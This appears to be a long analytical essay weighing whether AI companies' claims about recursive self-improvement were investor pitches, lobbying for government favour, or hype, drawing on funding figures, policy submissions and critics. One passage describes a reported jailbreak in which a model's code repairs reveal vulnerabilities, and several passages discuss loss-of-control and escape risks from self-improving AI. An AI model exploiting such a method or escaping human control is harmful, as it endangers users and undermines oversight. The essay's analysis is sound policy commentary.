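By early 2023, Anthropic was telling investors that the companies with the best 2025 and 2026 models would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles". The claim appeared in a pitch deck for its Series C fundraising round, which TechCrunch obtained and AIwire's *AI Startup Anthropic Pursues $5B Investment for OpenAI Showdown* (2023) summarises. Anthropic wanted to raise $5 billion over two years, having raised $704 million in its first two rounds. It planned to spend $1 billion on a model called "Claude-next", which would be ten times more powerful than the models of the day. It wrote that models of this kind could start to automate large parts of the economy.

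Anthropic described the planned model as an "algorithm for AI self-teaching", a phrase AIwire connects with constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of training a model partly on its own criticism of its answers. That method shapes a model's behaviour and doesn't involve designing a successor, so the phrase is weak evidence that Anthropic was promising RSI. In the lines AIwire quotes, Anthropic doesn't say why nobody could catch up. Compounding research is one possible reason. Another is cost, since few companies could afford a billion-dollar model in 2023 and fewer could afford the one after it. It's also unclear whether by "anyone" Anthropic meant only new start-ups or OpenAI as well, which would be a much more ambitious claim.

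So far, no company has pulled too far ahead for others to catch. Anthropic had a very strong first half of 2026, but its quarterly growth then fell to about 45%, a third of the previous quarter's rate, according to Hindustan Times' *Don’t expect supersize profits from Anthropic any time soon*. Meta and Microsoft, two of its big customers, were pushing their staff towards in-house tools, and daily use of OpenAI's Codex had risen tenfold since early August. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thought Anthropic's models had fallen behind for part of the summer before Claude Opus 5.5 restored its lead. If a company can lose and regain the lead within months, the lead isn't compounding much yet. The 2023 prediction was about the cycles after 2026, though, so it could still come true.

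The document also helps explain why the companies began to say these things in public. In 2023 Anthropic was trying to raise $300 million at a valuation of $4.1 billion, and could make its case privately to a few investment firms. In November 2026 it was selling shares to anyone with a brokerage account, so it had to make the case in public. Some of the change in its public statements may therefore reflect a change in its investors rather than in its beliefs. This can't explain OpenAI's public deadlines, which it set while it was still privately owned.

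### More chips or better methods

OpenAI has told investors that its advantage compounds too, but mostly through customers and chips. In a 2026 funding announcement, it described a flywheel in which more computing power produces better models and better models attract more use, which increases demand for computing power. In *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors*, Kim describes a memo that OpenAI sent its investors that spring with the subject line "Compute is the ballgame". The memo's argument does not depend on AI doing any research. OpenAI gave its own capacity as 1.9 gigawatts in 2025, up from 0.2 in 2023, and estimated Anthropic's at 1.4. It planned to have 30 gigawatts by 2030, and expected Anthropic to have seven or eight by the end of 2027.

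In its roadshow video of November 2026, Anthropic asked investors to look at something other than the number of chips. It defines "total effective compute" as physical capacity multiplied by every compute multiplier the company has discovered, a multiplier being a method that gets more out of the same hardware:

effective compute = physical compute × first multiplier × second multiplier × …

In Anthropic's example, a fourfold multiplier lets the company train the same model with a quarter of the computing power, or use all 100 units to train a more intelligent model that would previously have needed 400. Multipliers stack, so a later discovery that doubled efficiency would let the same 100 units do the work of 800. Anthropic told investors that multipliers give it an advantage that is "hard to replicate". Its forecast that Claude will find them by itself describes RSI in terms of cost.

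The argument suits a company with fewer chips than its main rival. By OpenAI's figures for 2025, Anthropic would have matched OpenAI's effective compute if its methods had been about 36% more efficient. But OpenAI's researchers are also looking for more efficient methods, and researchers who change employers can take those ideas with them. If the ideas spread between companies within a few months, the company with more chips stays ahead.

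The video's example of what Claude can already do is an impressive piece of engineering rather than a discovery. Anthropic says that adapting its software to a new family of chips used to take dozens of engineers several months. In 2026 Claude Mythos got Claude running on AMD chips in three days with almost no human help. This saved a lot of skilled labour and may have let Anthropic buy chips that it couldn't otherwise have used. But it is well-defined work with a checkable result, which is what current models do best. Finding a new training method is closer to open-ended research, and Anthropic described that as something Claude would do in the future, without giving a date.

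Anthropic's accounts are consistent with its methods having improved but can't prove it. According to Hindustan Times, the company's spending on computing power fell from 251% of sales in the first quarter of 2025 to 48% in the second quarter of 2026, and Anthropic credits improvements in its models with making its technology cheaper to develop and run. Applying those percentages to its revenue shows that spending rose about sixfold, from roughly $0.9 billion to $5.6 billion a quarter, while revenue rose thirtyfold. Growing demand for Claude would have lowered the ratio considerably even without better methods.

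### The money at stake

On 13 November 2026, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei told investors at JPMorgan's headquarters that computing power was the company's "deepest business dilemma" (Ghaffary and Forgash, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei calls computing power deepest business dilemma*). He explained that Anthropic has to decide a year or two ahead how much to buy, without knowing what its revenue will be. If it buys too little, it can't serve customers or invent new technology, and if it buys too much, it could overextend itself financially. He said paying for computing power was one of the main reasons for going public.

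Anthropic has committed to $900.9 billion in purchases and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). Of this, $70.7 billion falls due in the year to September 2027, and much of the rest extends to 2045. Its IPO raised more than $81.3 billion, including about $2 billion that went to existing shareholders, according to NPR's *Anthropic IPO raises record $81.3 billion on strong AI demand* (2026). Six months earlier, private investors had put in $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion. Garfinkle (2026), in *Anthropic confidentially files its S-1 first*, describes demand for that round as "relentless".

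OpenAI closed its largest funding round in the spring. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026) reports that Amazon agreed to provide $50 billion of the total, with $35 billion conditional on OpenAI either going public or reaching a technological milestone. This gave OpenAI a direct financial interest in either making technical progress or going public.

| Date | Company | Purpose | Amount | Figure given by |
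|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2023 | Anthropic | Two-year fundraising goal | $5 billion | AIwire |
| October 2025 | OpenAI | Commitments for computing capacity | about $1.4 trillion | Harvey |
| By 1 April 2026 | OpenAI | Private funding round | $122 billion | Bloomberg |
| May 2026 | Anthropic | Private funding round | $65 billion | Garfinkle |
| 10 November 2026 | Anthropic | Purchase commitments and leases | $900.9 billion | Observer |
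| 18 November 2026 | Anthropic | First public sale of shares | $81.3 billion | NPR |

Investors have tolerated losses. Anthropic's operating loss grew from $2.98 billion in 2024 to $8.06 billion in 2025, according to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*, and its valuation still rose steeply. But thezvi points out that by 30 June 2026 Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion and still had about $131.7 billion of it in cash and short-term investments. It needed the new money to meet its purchase commitments.

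It is much less clear that RSI persuaded anyone to invest. Investors ordered about six times as many shares as Anthropic was offering, but they could also see its revenue growing about twelvefold in a year, which is reason enough for many people to invest. After the JPMorgan event, the investor Bill Ackman told Ghaffary and Forgash that Amodei had impressed him as a "very thoughtful, measured CEO". He was praising Amodei as a manager, and could have said the same of someone running a company with no interest in RSI. When Anthropic announced the May round, it said the money would go towards safety research, more computing power to meet demand, and products and partnerships.

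The largest backers have spread their money rather than bet on one company pulling away from the rest. Nvidia put $30 billion into OpenAI in the spring and was one of the partners in a $26 billion private placement that Anthropic arranged alongside its share sale. Google, which trains its own competing models, was another. Investors who expected a small lead to become permanent, and knew who had it, would put everything into that company. These backers seem to be allowing for several possible winners, or for several survivors. They also have a commercial motive, because AI developers spend much of what they raise on chips and cloud services, which Nvidia and Google sell.

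### Whether the message attracts researchers

Recruitment gives companies another reason to talk publicly about RSI, since they can't privately pitch every talented doctoral student. Start-ups founded on the idea depend even more on this publicity because they have no successful product to point to. The technology analyst Michael Spencer, quoted in *RSI Is the New AGI*, observed that the latest very large seed rounds (a start-up's first substantial funding) had gone to companies working on RSI.

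One such company is Recursive Superintelligence. Its cofounder Jeff Clune gives three reasons in *Why I work on self-improving AI despite the risks*. He expects the benefits, such as cures for diseases, to outweigh the dangers. He thinks people will inevitably build self-improving AI, so the best he can do is help make it safe. He also believes the same methods can improve safety, since he and colleagues have already used them to automatically search for weaknesses in existing models.

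Clune's second reason is particularly useful to recruiters because it can win over people who are frightened of the technology. If RSI is coming anyway, refusing to work on it only leaves the work to people who may be less careful. A company that announces RSI is near makes this argument more persuasive, whether or not it intends to. Clune addresses people with this fear directly when he writes that the field needs the best minds, "especially those who care about AI safety".

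Still, he is poor evidence that the companies' publicity attracts staff. He has thought about self-improving AI for over a decade and published a paper on it in 2019, years before OpenAI named any dates. He helped to create the message, so it can hardly be what attracted him. He also wrote the essay as a founder who presumably needs to hire, so he had cause to present his reasons well, even if they are sincere.

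Money is an obvious alternative explanation for why people join the larger companies. Mint's *Anthropic IPO raises $81 billion at $1.75 trillion valuation* cites an estimate by the research firm Sacra that around 2,800 Anthropic employees could each hold vested shares worth at least $1 million before tax. That would be roughly half of the company's staff, which numbered about 5,300 in September 2026. The two explanations are hard to separate, because an employee who expects RSI also expects the shares to be worth more.

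The message can also put people off. Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, left Anthropic in September 2026, warning that the technology could threaten humanity's survival. Exame's *Do fim do mundo ao próximo Claude* (2026) reports that he accused both companies of advancing irresponsibly towards systems that can improve themselves. One resignation, like one founder's essay, is weak evidence about thousands of employees. Better evidence would be a jump in applications after Anthropic's June post, or recruits who turned down more money elsewhere because they wanted to work on RSI. Without such evidence, the claim that the message attracts staff is plausible but mostly untested.

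### A pitch can be profitable and believed

A statement that helps a company raise money may still be sincere. In May 2026 Anthropic had just put its expectations about RSI into writing for a new institute. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) described the institute as an extension of Anthropic's brand as the responsible laboratory, but said this didn't make the admission about RSI "less real". Clark told Axios that the aim had always been to tell the whole story, including the risks and the possible abundance, and to get Anthropic ahead of the next big question. Trying to get ahead of the question is consistent with both public relations and real worry.

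Sincere belief would, if anything, make the competition fiercer. A chief executive who thinks the leader's advantage will compound has to raise as much money as possible before a rival does, even if he has no personal interest in money. Someone who cares mainly about safety may reason the same way, because they want a careful company to be in front. Believers and opportunists would both be likely to raise money aggressively, so one can't tell from the fundraising whether an executive is sincere.

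The warnings seem more informative, because a pure sales pitch would leave them out. On 19 November, the day Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei talked about misuse, economic disruption and loss of control over AI systems, and said the hardest safety work was still to come. Business Today's *Dario Amodei vows to resist business pressure on AI safety* reports that the shares closed up 17%. Anthropic had also warned in its prospectus of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Companies have legal reasons to list every conceivable risk in a prospectus, so that warning is weaker evidence of candour than the speech.

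But a warning of this kind also implies that the product is powerful, and an investor may take the risk that it could escape human control as a sign that it will be worth a great deal. The first day's trading doesn't suggest that Amodei frightened many buyers away, although the price might have risen further without the warnings. His September call to slow down is similarly ambiguous, because the leader would keep its lead if every developer slowed by the same amount. thezvi reads the prospectus as saying that Anthropic would not slow down alone.

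Anthropic did slow down a little after the sale. On 30 November Amodei announced that it would wait 14 days before using any new advanced model to help build its successors. Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) points out that he had recommended 60 to 90 days, and takes the shorter period as a sign of the pressure on AI companies from investors who want new models. The wait would matter little if Anthropic's rival were a year behind, but if the rival were only a month behind, Anthropic would give up about half of its lead with the first model it held back.

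## The case that they were seeking government favour

Amodei addressed his recommendation of 60 to 90 days to Congress. Governments can give AI companies things that investors can't, such as permission to build power plants, a ban on selling chips to Chinese rivals, or a law that every competitor has to obey. A company that expected talk of RSI to help it get these would have a reason to talk about it even with no shares to sell.

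People who suspect this motive usually think the companies wanted one of two benefits. The first is support, meaning electricity, quick permits, federal contracts, export controls on China and few rules at home. The second is protection from smaller rivals, through rules that only large companies can afford to follow. These benefits call for nearly opposite requests. A company seeking support would tell officials that RSI will decide the race with China and ask them to remove obstacles, while one seeking protection would stress the danger and ask for tests, licences and inspectors.

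### A lead over China that could last

In January 2025 DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released a reasoning model that roughly matched OpenAI's o1, and Nvidia's shares fell about 17%. Amodei argued in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that export controls on American chips had become more important, even though DeepSeek's success with limited access to those chips might make the controls seem pointless.

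He began by observing that when training gets cheaper, companies spend as much as before, or more, on a smarter model instead of buying fewer chips. He expected that building AI smarter than almost all people at almost everything would take millions of chips and tens of billions of dollars, and would most likely happen in 2026 or 2027. Several American companies would have the chips. China might smuggle in tens of thousands, but $100 billion of purchases is much harder to hide than $1 billion, so he thought well-enforced export controls could keep China from getting millions.

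Amodei brings in RSI at the end of the argument, to explain why being first might matter for long. If only the United States and its allies had such AI, he wrote, it was unclear whether their lead would last. But it might, because "AI systems can eventually help make even smarter AI systems", so "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage". This resembles the argument about compounding leads that appeals to investors, but it is somewhat stronger for countries. A follower a year behind can ordinarily do next year what the leader did this year, but export controls, if they work, deny it the chips to do so.

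Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had made much of this case in June 2024 in his essay series *Situational Awareness*. He argued that automated AI researchers could compress a decade of algorithmic progress into a year or less, and that a lead of a year or two over China could then become a decisive military advantage. Amodei presented this only as a possibility and tied it to a single request.

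That request also suited Anthropic commercially, since controls would hold back its competitors. 404 Media's *Anthropic CEO Says Limiting China's Access to AI Chips Is Existentially Important* objected to the choice Amodei offered, between a world dominated by an all-powerful American AI and one dominated by a Chinese equivalent. Amodei had tried to pre-empt this objection in a footnote, saying he wanted to deny China military dominance, not the medical or scientific benefits of AI. But if AI did improve itself as fast as his argument requires, it is hard to see how controls could withhold only the military benefits.

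### What the companies asked the White House for

In early 2025 the White House invited proposals for an AI Action Plan. The companies asked for nearly everything on the list in their replies. If they were using recursive self-improvement to win government support, one would expect those replies to mention it.

Lehane (2025), writing for OpenAI on 13 March, warned that the Chinese Communist Party was determined to overtake the United States by 2030 and that the American lead "is not wide and is narrowing". On these grounds, he wanted Washington to override state laws on the security of frontier models. State legislators had already introduced 781 AI bills that year. He proposed protecting companies from liability if they cooperated voluntarily with the federal government. He also asked for tax credits and loans for data centres, faster approval of AI tools for federal use, national security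 contracts, and the right to train on copyrighted material. Without that right, he said, the race with China would be "effectively over".

The submission doesn't mention automated research. Lehane comes closest when he writes that the time it takes to improve a model "keeps decreasing". As support, he points out that computers now beat people at a new benchmark within a year or two, where it once took 20 years. He doesn't attribute the faster pace to AI doing any of the work. He also promises a "flywheel", but it consists of freedom, productivity, prosperity and innovation.

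A week earlier, Anthropic (2025) had asked for 50 gigawatts of new power for the AI industry by 2027. It had projected that training a single frontier model would by then take about five gigawatts. It wanted the government to find every instance in which federal employees process text, images, audio or video, and to give those employees AI to help. It also wanted tighter export controls, including on the H20, a chip that Nvidia was still allowed to sell to China. It wrote that these controls would let the United States keep "a durable lead in frontier AI development".

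Amodei's January essay had used almost the same words and had given AI's help in building AI as a reason the lead might last. Anthropic left that reason out of the submission. It did tell officials to expect, perhaps by late 2026, AI that could match Nobel laureates in most disciplines, including computer science, and work alone for weeks. Officials could have inferred what such systems might do for AI research, but Anthropic didn't state it.

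The omission counts against the idea that the companies advertised RSI to win support. Anthropic had published the argument only weeks before. Perhaps it thought officials would find the argument far-fetched. Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* in June 2026 that AI had looked to most policymakers in earlier years like the latest consumer app, and that it had been hard to interest them in anything beyond leaving it alone. That would explain the omission, but it would also mean that advertising RSI was a poor way to win favours from this government in 2025.

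The companies did well without advertising recursive self-improvement. When the administration published its plan in July, Anthropic welcomed faster permits for data centres and power and more use of AI in federal agencies. In *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan*, it noted that many of the recommendations reflected its own submission. The plan still lacked strict export controls and a requirement that developers disclose their safety practices. Google had also asked for lighter rules, complaining that copyright and privacy laws could limit its access to the data it needed for training, according to Silicon Republic's *US AI Action Plan* (2025).

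On 27 October 2025, the day before the livestream on which Altman and Pachocki gave their dates, OpenAI (2025) wrote to the White House again, this time about energy. The feedback loop it described was between AI and the electricity grid. OpenAI said AI was already helping to forecast demand and design better systems, so more power for AI would make power generation more efficient.

### RSI as a reason for rules

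RSI became prominent in what the companies told governments in June 2026, and by then they were using it to argue for oversight. OpenAI reported "early signs" of RSI in its blueprint. Anthropic argued in a post on 4 June that the world should be able to slow or pause frontier development. Financial Express's *Anthropic warns ‘self-improving AI’ could arrive sooner than expected* adds that the company wanted an agreement between countries and companies, with a way to verify compliance.

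In an essay later that month, Amodei turned this into a proposal for American law. Models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power would have to be tested by a qualified outside body in four areas: cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three dangers. The government could block a model that failed. Amodei compared the system to the Federal Aviation Administration's certification of aircraft. He also wanted safeguards against political favouritism, since an agency that can block a company's main product has a lot of power over it.

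On 30 November, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposing five principles for legislation, including speed limits to prevent full RSI. Companies would have to assess a model's risks before training it or using it internally, so regulators would be involved well before there was a product to sell.

He still supported export controls, but he now gave a different reason for them. According to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), he wanted to stop shipments of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, cut off remote access from China to data centres, and crack down on distillation, the practice of training a model on another model's outputs. In January 2025 he had argued that the American lead might compound into lasting superiority. By November 2026 he was also arguing that a bigger lead would give American companies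 time to work on safety and develop their models more carefully.

American developers may not have much of a lead to give up. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of the essay, gives Amodei's estimate that American companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. A developer that trained two frontier models a year and held each one back from research for 60 to 90 days would do research without its newest model for four to six months of that year. Its progress would be delayed by less than that, because its older models could still help, but a rival that didn't wait would still gain on it.

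President Trump has drawn the opposite conclusion from the same race, citing the risk of China catching up as a reason for lighter rules, InfoCom reports. Amodei's 2025 argument that a temporary lead can become permanent supports Trump's position, because it implies that a country shouldn't slow down. A company that was talking about RSI to get government support would have stopped at that argument.

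### The charge of regulatory capture

In October 2025, David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was Trump's AI adviser until 2026, accused Anthropic in a post of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (quoted in Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Regulatory capture means that an industry, or its largest companies, gets the rules or the regulator to serve its interests. Sacks also blamed Anthropic for a "state regulatory frenzy" that he said was hurting start-ups.

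He had been making a similar complaint since May of that year. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), which firmly supports him, quotes him calling loss of control and mass unemployment "legitimate things to worry about" but saying that Anthropic exaggerated them far beyond the evidence.

The case for his view starts with costs that don't shrink with the size of the company. Suppose that testing, lawyers and security audits cost $50 million a year. Financial Express reported that Anthropic expected to reach annualised revenue of $50 billion in June 2026, so it would spend a thousandth of its revenue on them. A start-up with revenue of $100 million would spend half. Waiting for approval is also expensive for a small company. In August 2026 Sacks described the kind of testing body that Amodei and Hassabis favoured as a "DMV for AI", after the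 state offices where Americans queue for driving licences. He predicted that every model would have to wait for approval while China pulled ahead.

Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) argues that the auditors who do the testing would come from an AI safety movement tied to Anthropic by money, friendship and marriage. The piece relies heavily on insinuation, but a regulator would have trouble finding people who understand frontier models and have no connection to the companies that build them. Brivael Le Pogam, a cofounder of the video start-up Argil, complained that Amodei had written pages on aligning AI and nothing on aligning the officials who could switch it off. He thought companies with large legal teams would end up writing the rules meant to govern them.

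Anthropic also has a financial motive to seek regulation. *Why Dario Amodei needs AI regulation for Anthropic to stay on top* (Doescher, 2026) argues that unless Anthropic's revenue keeps accelerating, the company needs the industry to remain an "effective oligopoly". A company with Anthropic's purchase commitments would suffer if cheaper competitors drove prices down. The prospect of RSI strengthens the case for regulation. If AI could soon build its own successors, lawmakers couldn't wait for years of evidence, and they would have a reason to regulate what a company does internally before it releases anything.

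Anthropic first responded mostly by stressing how much it agreed with the administration. The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"* reports that Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said the company was "extremely lined up" with the White House in many areas. Crypto News Navigator's *Anthropic CEO refutes inaccurate claims from Trump's AI czar* quotes Amodei's statement that Anthropic and the administration "want the same thing", including an American lead in AI. Nolan (2025), in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*, reports that Amodei aligned himself with Vice President JD Vance. These statements don't rebut the charge, because a company seeking regulatory capture would also make them.

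The better answer is the rules Anthropic has supported, which it points out exempt smaller developers. The state laws it backed in California, New York and Illinois are transparency laws that require developers to disclose their safety procedures and tests and to report serious incidents. They cost far less to follow than a licensing system would. Its 2026 proposal for mandatory testing applies only above a threshold of computing power, which would spare most start-ups, but not one trying to become a frontier developer. That start-up would already need billions of dollars for chips, so $50 million for compliance is unlikely to stop it.

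Two details of the November proposal also fit badly with regulatory capture. Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed, and he wants companies to remain liable for harm even when they follow the rules. A company seeking government protection would normally ask for a single national rulebook and immunity for companies that follow it. OpenAI requested something close to this in March 2025. It wanted state rules overridden and participants protected from liability, although it also wanted the federal part to be voluntary and the benefits to reach companies of all sizes.

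Sacks replied to the November essay by asking whether Amodei was "unaware of what his own lobbyists have been pushing for". If the lobbyists' private requests did differ from Amodei's public ones, the difference would be much better evidence of capture than anything in the essays.

The exemptions don't answer the charge that Anthropic wants to restrain its large rivals. By 30 November it had adopted its 14-day wait and postponed the start of training on its next model by at least six weeks. Google had released four Gemini 4 models since mid-October, and its Logan Kilpatrick had said in September that it was seeing "early signs of recursive self-improvement". A legal speed limit would make Google wait as well. Anthropic would want that whether it was sincerely worried about RSI or merely disliked falling behind.

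Which companies a waiting period would slow down depends on how lawmakers write it. Anthropic's internal rule covers models that advance the frontier. If Congress copied that rule, the leader would have to wait and a company catching up would not, so a leader trying to keep its position would have little reason to request it. If every new model above a certain size had to wait, companies would be more likely to keep their current positions.

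Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, wrote that after years of judging corporate claims he thought Clark and Amodei "aren't faking". He may well be right, but sincerity doesn't remove the risk that Sacks describes. Well-meant rules can still protect large companies, and sincere regulators can still come to share the industry views of the companies they know best.

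### What they got

| Request | Who made it | Result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| More power, faster permits, more federal use of AI | OpenAI and Anthropic, March 2025 | The administration adopted all three as aims in July 2025 |
| Stricter controls on chip exports to China | Anthropic, from January 2025 | Not in the July 2025 plan as Anthropic wanted; still asking in November 2026 |
| Federal law to override state AI laws | OpenAI, March 2025 | Congress had largely stalled on AI legislation |
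| Disclosure of safety practices | Anthropic, from 2025 | Laws in California, New York and Illinois |
| Mandatory outside testing | Anthropic, June 2026 | Voluntary arrangements only |
| A legal speed limit on RSI | Amodei, November 2026 | A cool reception |

The federal government granted the companies the most when their requests didn't mention RSI. By the end of 2026, the requests that relied on RSI had produced voluntary promises at most, so if the companies were talking about RSI to win favours, it hadn't worked very well.

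The administration did move some way towards oversight. In July 2025 Trump had called AI a "beautiful baby" and warned against holding it back with "foolish rules". According to *How Anthropic Courted Trump* (Alberto, 2026), the New York Times reported in May 2026 that he was considering an executive order to have the government review new models before their release. Trump postponed the order, saying he disliked parts of it, and the White House made the review voluntary. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which followed in September, was also voluntary. Amodei welcomed the accord because it called for steps similar to the embedded evaluators he had proposed earlier that month in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, but he warned that one company backing out could endanger the public.

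Alberto attributes much of the change to Claude Mythos Preview, which he calls Anthropic's most persuasive lobbying tool. Anthropic had described the model as better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. Sacks had also left his post by then, and worry about AI had spread to voters of both parties. Mythos alarmed officials because of what it could do to computer networks, and the executive order emphasised cybersecurity, so we can infer little from this success about whether talk of RSI impresses them. But the success might have encouraged Anthropic to try such talk. The company had just seen a frightening demonstration shift a government that had ignored years of warnings, and it published its figures on AI building AI a few weeks later.

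Relations then got much worse. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* (2026) reports that on 12 June, eight days after that post, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models, citing unspecified national security concerns. The department used export controls, which Anthropic had been urging the government to use against China. In *AI #173*, thezvi describes the result as a shutdown, and the models were still unavailable a week later.

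According to thezvi, the dispute began with a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards, that Amazon had reported to officials. A user could ask Claude Fable 5 to fix some code and learn from the repairs where the code was vulnerable. When officials phoned Amodei, he explained why he saw no need to take the model down, and they complained that he wasn't taking them seriously. thezvi sides with Anthropic, arguing that a model can't be good at writing secure code without being able to expose vulnerabilities this way. Anthropic was also helping the government, having reportedly placed half a dozen engineers with the National Security Agency earlier that month to work on offensive cyber operations.

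### Would a company seeking favour have kept the message?

If Anthropic had mainly wanted to please the White House, it would have made sense after October 2025 to talk only about beating China. Instead, it kept warning about recursive self-improvement, each time asking for stronger rules, even after the Commerce Department had shown how much damage it could do to the company. This is decent evidence against the simplest form of the favour-seeking explanation. The evidence would be stronger if the warnings had led to the June order, but that seems to have come from a dispute about a jailbreak. The warnings did displease Sacks, but this doesn't seem to have frightened investors or customers.

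Congress and state legislatures matter to Anthropic as well as the White House, and states had already passed laws it supported. Stanton (2026) points out in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that the November essay appeared weeks before Democrats were due to take control of both houses of Congress, after midterm elections in which voters showed they were unhappy about AI. A message that annoyed the president could appeal to the Democrats about to write the laws. But Amodei had already called for binding rules in June, when nobody knew who would win, so the timing is weaker evidence of favour-seeking than it seems.

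Amodei hasn't offered the most enthusiastic of those Democrats what they want either. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI too powerful for people to control. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) quotes Casar's response to the essay, that blog posts are nice but "laws are better". On the right, *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes a "chilly reception" for the proposals outside Anthropic. Amodei's position that companies should slow down but keep building satisfies neither side, though it allows Anthropic to stay in business.

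All of this concerns Anthropic. OpenAI spent 2025 asking for lighter rules and called for mandatory national rules only in September 2026. The president had resisted such rules, so it is hard to call OpenAI's request flattery. But OpenAI had wanted relief from differing state laws since at least March 2025, and a national law could also provide that, depending on how Congress wrote it.

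## The case that it was hype

The most careful version of the argument that it was hype is that the companies had good evidence that AI was speeding up parts of their research, but presented it as a sign that AI would soon build its own successors, for which they had much less evidence. People use the term "recursive self-improvement" (RSI) for both, which made the difference in evidence easy to miss. Investors, recruits and legislators all gave the companies reasons to talk about RSI, but those reasons don't show that the companies exaggerated.

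A claim is hype if the speaker had little evidence for it at the time, even if the speaker believed it and it later came true. Outsiders often can't tell whether a claim is hype, because a company may have good evidence that it keeps private. Pachocki's "internal results", for example, could be strong or weak.

### From a coding tool to a closed loop

What people call self-improvement falls into four stages. In the first, people do the research and AI helps. In the second, AI carries out whole tasks that people choose and check. In the third, AI chooses its own questions and runs projects under supervision. In the fourth, which is RSI in the strict sense, no people are involved. The table places four company statements on this scale.

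| Statement | Wording | Earliest stage at which it would be true |
|---|---|---|
| Altman, June 2025 | "a larval version of recursive self-improvement" | First |
| Zuckerberg, July 2025 | "glimpses of our AI systems improving themselves" | Unclear, since he gave no example |
| OpenAI's blueprint, 3 June 2026 | "early signs" of RSI | First |
| Anthropic's essay, 4 June 2026 | RSI "could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for" | Fourth, which Anthropic said it had not reached |

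Altman's word "larval" implies that today's coding help will grow into the closed loop, as larvae normally grow into adults, but whether it will is the point in dispute. "Early signs" has a similar effect. Zuckerberg's "themselves" leaves out the engineers, who presumably contributed to the improvement.

A broad definition isn't dishonest if the speaker is open about it. The philosopher Toby Ord deliberately uses RSI for everything from people doing almost all the work to AI doing all of it, and includes cases where the gains soon taper off. On his definition, knowing that RSI has begun is almost no help in predicting whether an intelligence explosion will follow. A broad definition becomes misleading when a company demonstrates RSI in that sense and its audience assumes the consequences of the strict one.

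The science fiction writer Ted Chiang had found a related weakness in Good's original argument. In *Why Computers Won't Make Themselves* (2021), he compares it to Anselm's medieval proof of the existence of God, because in both "a lot of the work is being done by the initial definitions". Good's machine by definition designs machines better than people do, but the definition doesn't show whether anyone can build one.

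*Against the singularity hypothesis*, a philosophy paper, gives a more useful test by dividing the strong claim into three parts: a quantity, accelerating growth in that quantity, and a resulting break in human history. The quantity is the general intelligence of AI systems, but Anthropic's best-known figures in June 2026 measured amounts of code.

### Objections to the June evidence

That month, Mark Riedl, a professor of computing at Georgia Tech, posted that "the big AI companies are all jumping on the 'recursive self-improvement' hype train" (quoted in Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*). The topic had clearly become fashionable, but every company would also start talking about it if coding agents improved at all of them at about the same time. *RSI Is the New AGI* lists OpenAI among the organisations that took advantage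 of the attention Anthropic had drawn, but OpenAI's blueprint came out a day before Anthropic's essay.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *No need to panic about Anthropic's new blog*, called the essay "to some degree" a "bait and switch", because Anthropic raised the fear of losing control of AI when it had shown only faster coding, "entirely under human control". He accepted that the progress was real and thought the argument for slowing down deserved consideration. But he expected human-level AI to need new ideas, which faster coding wouldn't supply.

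Marcus was a little unfair to the essay. Anthropic had defined RSI strictly and written "We are not there yet", but Marcus, for his post, took RSI to mean a useful coding tool and said it had been achieved. Anthropic had also described agents that designed their own experiments, which is more than faster coding. Still, Marcus was right that the measurements came from the first two stages, while the fear of losing control is mainly about the fourth.

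Other critics objected to counting lines of code. A compiler, which translates a programmer's code into processor instructions, also produces far more code than its users write. Many compilers translate the code for their own next version, yet nobody expects them to cause an intelligence explosion.

Anthropic had conceded that lines of code were a poor measure, and it offered better ones. It had a language model sort coding problems by difficulty, and Claude's success rate on the hardest group, where even the criteria for success were unclear, rose from under 20% in September 2025 to 76% in May 2026. In April the company also shipped more than 800 fixes that cut errors in its API, the interface through which other companies' software uses Claude, by a factor of 1,000. These are real gains in engineering. Anthropic's own engineers estimated that the fixes would have taken people four years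 without AI, but they might never have spent that long on such fixes by hand.

Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns AI self-improvement could end in lost human control* raises the most damaging objection to the June essay, which is that Anthropic published no breakdown of how much of the recent improvement in its models came from AI's help and how much from additional computing power, more data and research led by people. Without this breakdown, a reader can't tell whether there is a feedback loop. Claude could write 80% of the code while nearly all the improvement came from a bigger budget. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, told Scientific American that the figures on code suggested a helpful technology and not "a great leap".

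### Bottlenecks and a test of open-ended research

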